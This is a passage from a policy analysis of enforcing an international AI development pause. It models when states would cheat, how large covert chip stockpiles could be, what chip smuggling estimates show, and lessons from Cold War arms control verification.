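The ozone treaty's monitoring would fall well short of this standard. If inspectors took six years on average to find a secret AI project, about as long as scientists took to notice the illegal CFC-11, they would have a 15% chance of finding it within 12 months.

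### Why the response window shrinks

The 12 months come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, which estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The paper puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but catching up would take longer because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms, and there would be less and less left to copy after the United States stopped.

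Gan calls this copying diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If δ is that share, G is the gap and a is the speed of the follower's own research, and all three start out constant, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

The ratio δG/a compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. When copying contributes 3.9 times as much as research, the follower takes twice the raw lead to catch up, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

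During a pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so the speed at which a country can do research doubles every year. A follower that starts a secret project in month 12 can therefore do research twice as fast as when the pause began. It can't copy any faster, so its catch-up time falls by less than half.

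If the leader can restart as soon as it learns of a breakout, its response window is the follower's catch-up time:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

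A country that refuses the agreement gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing. At month 24, deterring a breakout is still technically possible, but so burdensome that both countries would rather race. They are indifferent between pausing and racing when the window is 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause. Nobody has cheated by then, and an observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

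A fixed deadline for inspectors would therefore become too loose. A requirement to find any secret project within a year would be adequate on the first day. But if a project started at month 12, inspectors could find it ten months later, meet the requirement, and still be more than a month too late.

Nuclear inspectors work with similar quantities. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of conversion time, the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Conversion time depends mainly on the form of the material, so it doesn't get much shorter as a treaty goes on.

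One remedy is to limit the chips. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes designing a pause around how long a cheater would need to succeed. Negotiators took this approach in the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay recommends at least two to three years, so that the true figure would probably exceed one year even if the estimate were badly wrong. States could lengthen the time by holding fewer chips or destroying the most capable models.

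In Gan's model, an effective cap on chips would stop the response window from shrinking, because the window shrinks only while the follower's research capacity grows. But a state could also secretly break the cap, so inspectors would have to look for hidden chips as well as hidden research.

### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on the inputs. Gan reports these alternatives, each of which changes one feature of the main example:

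| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

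If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a secret project could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, which they don't have even on the first day.

The assumption that computing power doubles every six months is probably too pessimistic. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, so it has already slowed considerably. Slower growth lets a pause last longer. In Gan's version with two equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. Using a doubling time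 of nine months instead of six extends it to about month 17.

#### Rivals that are nearly equal

Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond to cheating. The follower in the main example relies on copying, which helps it less as it catches up. A follower with as many chips as the leader could rely on its own research, which doesn't have this limit. If it were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would sign at the original monitoring cost, but both could at half that cost, because they would then need a window of only 3.45 months.

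When two countries have equally capable AI, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If any lead were decisive, the other country would have no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. An agreement between equals is therefore possible only if a country needs a substantial lead before it can dominate. In Gan's example, an agreement cannot start if the required lead is six months, but it can last until month 22.8 if the required lead is 18 months.

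China may be closer to the United States in computing power than the main example implies. In that example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which under Gan's square-root rule corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so China has about a seventh as much. If each chip contributed equally to research, Gan's rule would put the speed of China's own research at about 37% of the American speed. Gan's nearest alternatives are 27% and 42%, for which cooperation ends at months 8.0 and 2.5, respectively.

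That comparison is rough, because Chinese companies also use chips abroad and neither country devotes all its chips to frontier research. The alternatives also imply that China would need between seven and a half and nine months to catch up, which conflicts with the estimate of a year. Still, this is a reason to think 18.9 months may be too optimistic, even if computing power grows more slowly than Gan assumes.

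#### Making compliance worth more

The last row of the table is the model's closest parallel to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, which discouraged cheating by making compliance more attractive. In the main example, the follower's safety research yields knowledge half as fast as the leader's. Gan considers an agreement in which both countries commit to the leader's standard and inspectors verify that they meet it.

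In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff for complying from 2.5 to 2.6. The higher payoff reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what both countries will pay for inspections. They then need a response window of only 5.44 months, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research makes monitoring more than 27% more expensive.

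Each percentage point taken off the risk of a joint pause adds about two months. Such reductions are useful, but they only change a date, and inspectors are still needed.

### A larger prize

In all these cases, controlling the world that AI creates is worth four times as much as surviving in it. Someone who expects AI to be winner-take-all might choose a much larger number. Gan does not vary this value, but the paper's formulas make it easy to do. The following figures are a new calculation, in which Z stands for the value of control and everything else stays as in the main example:

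| Z | C | T | K | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 54% |
| 20 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 5.8 | 62% |

The general formula is

p ≥ (0.35Z − 0.7)/(0.5Z + 0.2)

For very large Z, the constants hardly matter, and the required probability approaches 0.35/0.5, or 70%.

In the earlier example of the cheating condition, C and K stayed fixed, so a growing T pushed the required probability towards certainty. In Gan's model, C and K rise too, because a country has a chance of winning control in every case except the one where it waits while its rival advances. If it complies, it can expect half the prize. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts, and the cheater can again expect half the prize, but now has to win it in a dangerous race.

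That danger keeps the requirement below 100%. Each extra unit of Z adds 0.45 to the payoff from complying (half a unit times a 90% chance of survival), but only 0.3 to the payoff from racing after being caught, because the chance of survival there is 60%. A larger prize therefore also increases what a cheat loses if its rival responds in time.

If there were no risk of catastrophe, C and K would rise by the same amount, and the cheat's loss from getting caught would stay at 0.6, the extra cost of development. The required probability would then be 1 − 1.2/Z, which is 70% at Z = 4 and 94% at Z = 20, and approaches 100% as the prize grows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses agreements enforced partly by devices built into the chips, argues something similar without these numbers. It says an agreement is more stable if the first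 state to defect gains little, and if the agreement greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because states then lose more by abandoning it.

Unexpectedly, a bigger prize can make a pause last longer. At Z = 10 the countries need a window of 8.7 months, so cooperation ends shortly before month 12. At Z = 20 they need a window of only 6.7 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 20, slightly longer than in Gan's main example. A bigger prize requires more monitoring, but it also gives both countries more to lose in a race, and once the prize is big enough, the second effect is larger. This result depends on the cost of monitoring staying the same as the prize grows, but a government that wanted the prize more would presumably try harder to hide its cheating.

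The window needed to justify inspections also depends on the risk of catastrophe. With no such risk and Z at 4, the countries would gain so little from avoiding a race that the window would have to be 54 months.

An AI treaty can still be enforceable when the prize is very large. Enforcement then depends on whether governments think a race would be dangerous, and whether a rival that discovers a breakout can still rejoin the race.

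By EPA's figures, T was below C for the United States, the ozone treaty's most important member, so the required probability was zero. The same is true in Gan's example when Z is less than 2. Making CFCs gave no country control over any other, so Z was effectively zero for ozone.

### When restarting is too dangerous

The mechanism relies on a country being willing to restart development when it catches its rival cheating. In Gan's model, it is willing if the control it expects to recover is worth more than the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to its survival. In the main example, the control is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 4, or 1.2. Restarting is worthwhile because this exceeds the sum of 0.6 for development and 0.2 for the added risk.

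With the other inputs unchanged, a country that discovers cheating gains by restarting only if the prize, Z, is above about 2.67. Cheating becomes tempting once Z exceeds 2. Between those values, a country would gain slightly by cheating, and inspections would be useless because its rival would not respond to a breach it found.

More seriously, the 40% risk of catastrophe in the game is much lower than the risk in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model. As an example, the AI Futures Project gave an 18-month period of full-speed development, from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that AI takes over. In Gan's simulation, the total risk is 80% when both countries race.

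At that level, the threat to restart is not credible at first. A country that restarted would have only a 20% chance of surviving to enjoy its half of the control, so that half would be worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.4. This is less than the extra 0.6 that development alone would cost. The leader would rather wait and let the follower win. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

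Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months, the leader would be willing to restart, so its threat to do so becomes credible. By month 10.4, the shrinking response window has made monitoring too expensive. With these numbers, the agreement has no protection against cheating for the first six months, then holds for about four months in the middle of the pause.

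A much safer technology doesn't solve the problem either. Gan tries a version in which full-speed development carries a 25% risk and a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk. The leader would then restart from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 5.3. The mechanism works only if governments fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would rather lose than join one.

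Extreme fear might prevent cheating in another way. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out everything a country values, but can't be worse than that. If a disaster can be far worse than defeat, as Roussel and colleagues allow, a government too frightened to respond to a breakout may not dare to attempt one either.

The simulated benefit of a pause also depends on the generous assumption that the first country to finish developing expert-level AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's project. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk from 80% to 7%. If the follower instead eventually completes its own development with weaker safety research, the risk is 79%.

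### What else the model assumes

Gan did not estimate the payoffs, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption, and it affects the date more than almost anything else. The month in which cooperation ends is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. The shrinking window is a firmer result, because it follows whenever the follower's research capacity keeps growing while both countries' AI stands still. It appears in every variation where the countries have any time to respond.

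The model's definition of a successful breakout is harder to defend. It counts a breakout as decisive once the follower's AI passes the level at which the leader stopped. But in Gan's own simulation, when the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader restarts and still reaches expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. If all that mattered was reaching expert-level AI first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and T would be lower than 3.2. The model fits a world in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state can use it to disable its rival's weapons or computers.

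The leader, most obviously the United States, might also cheat. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond to the leader's secret advance. If that response time also shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to dominate, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors would, and this could restart a race that neither country wanted. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each month, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be about 30%. Researchers have studied this problem in other settings for decades. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a paper on how to schedule a limited number of inspections, mentions earlier models that allow for false alarms and missed violations. Governments would probably investigate before restarting the race, but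 that would use up part of the response window. In the main example, a two-month delay makes cooperation end eight months earlier.

The game also covers only one round of decisions. A country that starts a secret project can't abandon it, and the two sides can't renegotiate after the project is discovered. Gan thinks that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each country would have future agreements to lose. Renewals would also let members adjust the amount of monitoring as the window shrinks, which a treaty with fixed terms doesn't allow.

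Finally, the model includes only the financial cost of inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal information that helps an enemy. For AI, an inspector who can tell what a data centre is computing may also learn where it is vulnerable or how its algorithms work. If the follower learned the leader's algorithms this way, it would catch up faster, and the inspections would shorten the response window they are supposed to protect. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, so the leader would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away from its best research.

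## Estimates of how large a secret AI project could be

In Gan's model, a country that cheats can put its whole research capacity into the secret project, but a real cheater could use only the chips it had hidden from inspectors. If it had hidden few, the project might run too slowly to achieve anything before the pause ended. T, the payoff from undetected cheating, would then be much lower than the size of the prize suggests.

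The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040. The team wanted the plan to work even if each side cheated as hard as it could, so they had to estimate how many chips China could hide.

### How many chips a state could hide

The Plan A team's supplement on covert projects assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China begins a well-run effort to divert chips one year before the deal. According to a reader's comment on Larsen (2026), *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the supplement estimates that China could covertly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal starts, without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% interval, so the team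 sees a one-in-five chance that the share lies outside it. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, adds that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

The reader gives the median estimate for the size of a secret AI project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One of the authors replied that this is "before accounting for detection", so it measures what China could divert, some of which might later be found. A second figure, 500,000, comes from a branch of the scenario in which China does run a covert project. It might be what remains after detection, but the scenario gives it only as an assumption, and it is also well within the range for diverted chips.

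*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, uses a rounder number. Alexander reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because few companies design them, few factories make them and most sit in enormous data centres. That leaves 1.5% hidden. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which makes the figures easy to compare:

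| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the team's interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Team's median | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the team's interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Alexander's figure | 3 million | 1.5% |

The conversions are approximate, since the world would own more chips by the time the deal began.

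These figures depend on the standard of "unambiguous evidence". American intelligence might strongly suspect a project of this size long before it could prove that one existed. The figures apply if the United States would wait for proof before restarting its own programme, perhaps for fear of a false alarm. If strong suspicion would be enough, China could safely hide less than they imply.

### How long a hidden project would take

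According to Alexander, the team calculated that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

One reader of *AI 2040* asked why the covert project should take more than ten years to do one year of work. In the scenario, an open race would produce superintelligence in 2031 and the pause begins in early 2030, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044. One of the authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about half of the world's 200 million are working on AI research.

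Larsen gives a rule of thumb for the effect. With a tenth of the computing power, the feedback loop in AI research goes about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with k times less computing power is slower by a factor of

k^0.78

because 10^0.78 is about 6.

What this implies depends on which open project the hidden one is compared with. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents. At the other extreme, all the world's AI research in the scenario uses about 100 million. The following figures are a new and rough calculation from Larsen's rule, with the range from his interval in brackets. They show how many years a hidden project would need to do what the open one could do in a year:

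| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compared with a national project | Compared with all AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 22 (9–37) | 62 (18–120) |
| 1.5 million | 9.5 (4.8–14) | 26 (10–44) |
| 3 million | 5.5 (3.3–7.3) | 15 (7–24) |

The national project is probably the better comparison, because companies in a race keep many of their discoveries to themselves and their efforts can't simply be added together. On that basis, "more than a decade" looks safe for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, about right for one with 1.5 million, and too optimistic for one with 3 million. The scenario's covert project takes about 14 years, less than the table implies, presumably because it also learns from published research.

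Hidden projects would be faster still under Gan's model, in which research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A project with a tenth of the chips would be only 3.2 times slower, a figure just outside Larsen's interval. A project with 3 million H100-equivalents would take three years to do what the national project does in one.

Even three years is much longer than the 12-month response window in Gan's main example. The weakest monitoring that deters cheating in that example finds 32% of secret projects within 12 months. At the same monthly rate, it would find 68% within three years and 98% within ten. These figures are somewhat too high if a smaller project is harder to find each month, as it probably is. Still, if the estimated delays are roughly right, a treaty that limits a cheater to about 1% of the world's chips may not also need very good inspections.

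### What a hidden project would win

All of these projects are far larger than some treaties would allow. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for its national project, 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is about 2,000 times the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If everyone else obeyed that limit, even the smallest project in the table of hidden chips could soon have the most capable AI in the world.

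Under Plan A, legal AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when the two governments pause at about the level of the best human experts. A hidden project would first have to reach that level. One author thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might give it one under a complete halt. By 2040, a hidden project during a halt could have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold while no one else made progress, and be a few years from fully automating AI research.

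The reader who had proposed the halt, and wanted states to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, replied that Plan A has a worse weakness. A world under Plan A would be full of data centres and robots, and a state that secretly built a smarter AI could use it to seize some of them. In a world with few chips and robots, the same AI would have to build its own industry first, and other countries would notice. The reader put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a project that needed ten years would have to replace its chips while inspectors were watching the factories.

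Both points seem reasonable. A strict halt makes a small lead easier to get, but a lead in AI may be harder to turn into power when there is little else for the AI to control.

### What chip smuggling shows

Nobody has yet cheated on an AI treaty, but traders have for years broken the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025 (a 90% interval). The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

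#### How Epoch AI made the estimate

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the flow at each point separately and combined the results.

The estimate of chips leaving the supply chain started with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of these. In one, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that a Singaporean cloud company seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

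Epoch AI then corrected for errors in both directions. It assumed that the allegations were about 80% accurate, and that investigators had detected somewhere between 10% and 80% of all diverted chips, with a median of 25%. Using only the medians, the total would be

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

The published median for this method is lower, at 530,000, partly because Epoch AI also allows for the chance that many of the chips in the two big cases never reached China.

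The model estimates the Chinese market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Sales per seller are much less certain, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for a typical seller. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 chips.

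The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, though both have very wide ranges. The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based it partly on the shares of tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%) that authorities catch, but nobody knows whether they would catch a similar share of chip smuggling.

Other estimates are close, but they are not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used their figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also used part of their method.

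#### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide

The smuggled share, 3%, is about twice the top of Plan A's interval. Export controls are much weaker than a treaty with inspections would be, so this may not mean that Plan A underestimated how much a state could hide. No inspector can search data centres in China, where selling the banned chips is legal. Enforcement outside China has gaps too. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, criticised new American guidance for not requiring chip makers to check that their orders weren't going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. The guidance also let firms that had bought restricted equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice.

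Under Plan A, China would be a party to the deal. Both governments would audit the factories and trace existing chips through customer records, and every known chip would have to go to a data centre the other side could inspect.

The smuggled chips are also spread among many buyers. To use them for one secret project, a government would first have to collect them, and companies that had paid a high price for their chips would notice if they disappeared.

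Other differences between smuggling and a secret government project mean that the smuggling record understates how much a government could hide. The smugglers were mostly private traders who had to advertise to find customers, which is how reporters found them. A government would not need to advertise. It could also set aside chips that it had made itself or imported legally, and legal channels have supplied about two-thirds of China's computing power.

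Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate for smuggled chips is 25%, below the 32% that Gan's main example requires. The 25% includes chips that investigators learned about only after they had arrived, such as earlier shipments revealed when a repeat smuggler was caught. Detection that late doesn't recover the chips or count towards p, so the comparable figure for smuggling is lower than 25%.

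Past smuggling matters less each year because world chip production is growing so quickly. If China still had all 660,000 H100-equivalents in working order in 2029, they would be about 0.3% of the scenario's world total, well within Plan A's interval. So the smuggling estimates don't contradict Plan A's, but they suggest that Plan A's low figures depend on effective inspections. A state that could hide 3% of the world's chips in 2029 would have 6 million H100-equivalents. By Larsen's rule, such a project would take a little over three years to do the national project's year of work.

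### Cheating on declared chips

A state could also do forbidden research in the data centres it had declared. Counting chips doesn't prevent this, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing without learning military or commercial secrets.

The technology for checking compliance is not ready. Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to develop, which is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart were in 2024. If governments signed a treaty before it was ready, they might have to switch off many of their data centres until it was, or accept a period in which they could not check each other properly.

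The Plan A team's target for the finished system, as quoted by one reader of *AI 2040*, is 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the computing power. In the more recent *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), two of the same authors, Dean and Larsen, propose that AI companies record and publish how much of their computing power goes to making AI more capable. They argue that strong audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors, which shows how difficult the Plan A target may be to reach.

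If a treaty's inspectors had the same 6% error, that error could matter more than hidden chips. In the scenario, 6% of the computing power used for AI research is 6 million H100-equivalents, four times the median for a covert project. This comparison is pessimistic because Dean and Larsen's audits rely largely on companies' own records, whereas a treaty could put monitoring equipment in every data centre. The 6 million would also be spread over many companies in several countries, so no single cheater could use all of it.

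Inspectors can't put equipment at a site they don't know about. Hidden computing, unlike CFC-11, leaves nothing in the air to measure, so finding such a site would depend on purchase records, electricity use, spies and people willing to talk.

### What could overturn the estimates

The estimates above assume that a chip stays about equally useful to a hidden project throughout the pause, but better algorithms would make each chip more useful. If a new method let every chip do ten times as much research, a hidden project would work six times faster under Larsen's rule. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then need about 1.6 years, instead of 9.5, to do the national project's year of work.

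#### Research that reaches the hidden project

Plan A makes this problem worse in one respect, because it requires companies to publish their AI research, all of which a hidden project could read. It requires publication anyway so that governments can see what companies are doing and companies have less to gain from inventing new methods. Plan A aims for legal progress to come mainly from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy. It would also steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as methods that work only on very large numbers of chips. One commenter estimates that about 90% of progress in algorithms already comes from such improvements. If so, reading the published research would help a small project much less than a big one.

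It is doubtful that governments could control the direction of research. One reader, who prefers limits on chips, expects Plan A's rules to slow the improvement of algorithms by a factor of two at most. Inspectors can count chips and factories, but regulators of research would have to judge a stream of technical papers while politicians and companies pressed them on other matters. Larsen seems open to this view and thinks a version of Plan A that mainly limited computing power might be easier to enforce.

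A hidden project could save even more work by stealing a finished model from a company operating legally, or by training its own model on the answers of a better one. Larsen lists both as open problems. The scenario assumes that by January 2030 the member governments are confident they can prevent theft. If they were not, he writes, they could keep the pause in place until they were. A longer pause would be safer but would also give any existing hidden project more time.

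#### Falling computing needs

Even without leaks, the hidden project could rediscover forbidden methods. One reader points out that, on a common estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what a single H100 can do. In principle, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could then run more than a million minds as capable as a person's, or fewer minds at many times human speed. Nobody knows how to write such efficient software, and the estimate for the brain is very uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that current AI is far from the physical limit, and that a share of the world's chips that looks harmless today might not stay harmless.

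Alexander considers this one of the main reasons not to let a pause last too long. If dangerous AI needed only computers that a university can afford, anyone could hide enough of them, and governments that didn't trust each other could no longer make a deal. He expects this to happen within a few decades. Delaying it further might require very intrusive controls on research.

#### A late start

The delays in the table assume that an open race would have needed one more year. If AI already did most AI research when the treaty began, the remaining time could be three months. The project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then need about 2.4 years instead of 9.5, and one with 3 million would need 1.4 years. Inspectors would again have close to Gan's 12-month window.

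The Plan A team agrees that the deal's timing matters a great deal. One member told a reader that covert projects look manageable if the deal starts a year before AI can do all the coding in AI research, as it does in the scenario, and more so if it starts earlier, but that they become much more worrying if it starts after that point.

A late treaty could also give a cheater more time to prepare. For its interval, the team assumes that diversion begins one year before the deal, but governments might see a treaty coming several years ahead, especially if negotiations were slow. They could then set aside more chips before inspectors started counting. Good records of who owns AI chips would make this harder, and governments could start keeping them without waiting for a treaty.

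## Arms control history: cheating when the gain was military

No government was ever caught secretly breaking the ozone treaty to gain power over its rivals, but some have been caught breaking arms control treaties for that reason. Three cases are well documented: the Soviet Union's biological weapons, a Soviet radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, and Iraq's nuclear programme. The United States and the Soviet Union also discussed suspected breaches privately in a committee, which was something like the ozone procedure but between enemies.

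### After detection

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* about what happens after someone detects an arms control violation. Diplomats were arguing about how to catch cheats, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would follow. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it expects to gain more than it loses.

Iklé's RAND study of the year before, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), discusses four things that might happen to a cheat:

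- World opinion may turn against it.
- The injured country may respond politically.
- The injured country may take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement.
- The injured country may go further than that.

Iklé was asking what determines K, the term in the cheating condition for the payoff from cheating and being caught. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the punishment is military restoration, meaning the other country just restarts its own programme. Sanctions or an attack could reduce K further, but they also hurt the country that carries them out, and a cheat may doubt that the country will act.

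### The Standing Consultative Commission

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for such missiles. The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle compliance questions. *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1979) contains testimony from two American commissioners and a State Department account of the disputes up to then.

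Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and a group of advisers, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise any situation it found ambiguous without alleging a violation. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, testified that privacy let the two sides clear up a strange observation before outsiders decided that the treaty was failing.

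Unlike the ozone treaty's Implementation Committee, the Commission had only the two rivals as members and could not help a state get money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that it could not punish anyone either. At best, a complaint could lead to an explanation, a change in behaviour or a clearer rule.

By 1979 the Americans had raised eight complaints and the Soviets five. These are some of the more important ones:

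| Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Soviets were building silos of a new design, which might hold extra missiles | The Soviets said the silos were launch-control posts. American intelligence came to agree, and the United States closed the matter in 1977 |
| A Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, perhaps as a step towards a forbidden defence | The Soviets denied a violation, but the tracking soon stopped |
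| The Soviet SS-19 missile was too big to count as "light" | The Soviets had never accepted the American definition, so this was not a violation. Negotiators wrote a definition into the next treaty, SALT II |
| The Soviets had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers | The Soviets admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and finished the work by June 1976 |
| Shelters over American missile silos hid the work inside from Soviet satellites | The United States said the shelters were for bad weather. It cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979 |

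The Soviets' delay in scrapping old missile launchers closely resembles Russia's missed deadline for phasing out CFCs. SALT I let the Soviets put more missiles on submarines only as they scrapped older launchers. They admitted the delay, gave a date for finishing, and agreed not to start sea trials of any more of the new submarines before then. The Commission handled this kind of lapse about as well as the ozone committee would have.

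The Commission did less well with the SS-19, because the two governments disagreed about what the treaty should have said and could settle that only by negotiating another one. SALT II never came into force. More disputes followed in the 1980s. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) lists issues American officials were considering for the next session, including the SS-16 missile, the Backfire bomber and the rapid reloading of missile defences. In May 1986 the Reagan administration decided to stop observing the SALT limits, partly because of complaints the Commission had not resolved.

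#### What stood behind the talks

Each side relied on its own intelligence to monitor the other. SALT I barred both countries from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. When American agencies saw something suspicious, officials from several departments studied it and the president decided whether to raise it with the Soviets. An intelligence officer accompanied the delegation to keep it from revealing how the United States got its information. Graybeal thought that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

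Each side could also respond to cheating by building what the other was building or by leaving the treaty. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that the two countries normally designed their treaties to survive a significant violation and still leave the other side enough time to respond. The countries did not expect to catch every violation, but aimed to detect any that mattered militarily before it became dangerous. This is the same idea as the response window, which was long in the nuclear treaties because each country already had thousands of warheads, and a few more would not have let it disarm the other.

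### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar further inside might help guide interceptors over the whole territory. Large radars take years to build and are easy to see from space, so under this rule each side could see well in advance if the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the border it faced. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the radar had been under construction for several years, and the Americans expected it to start working in 1987. They feared it would become the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence.

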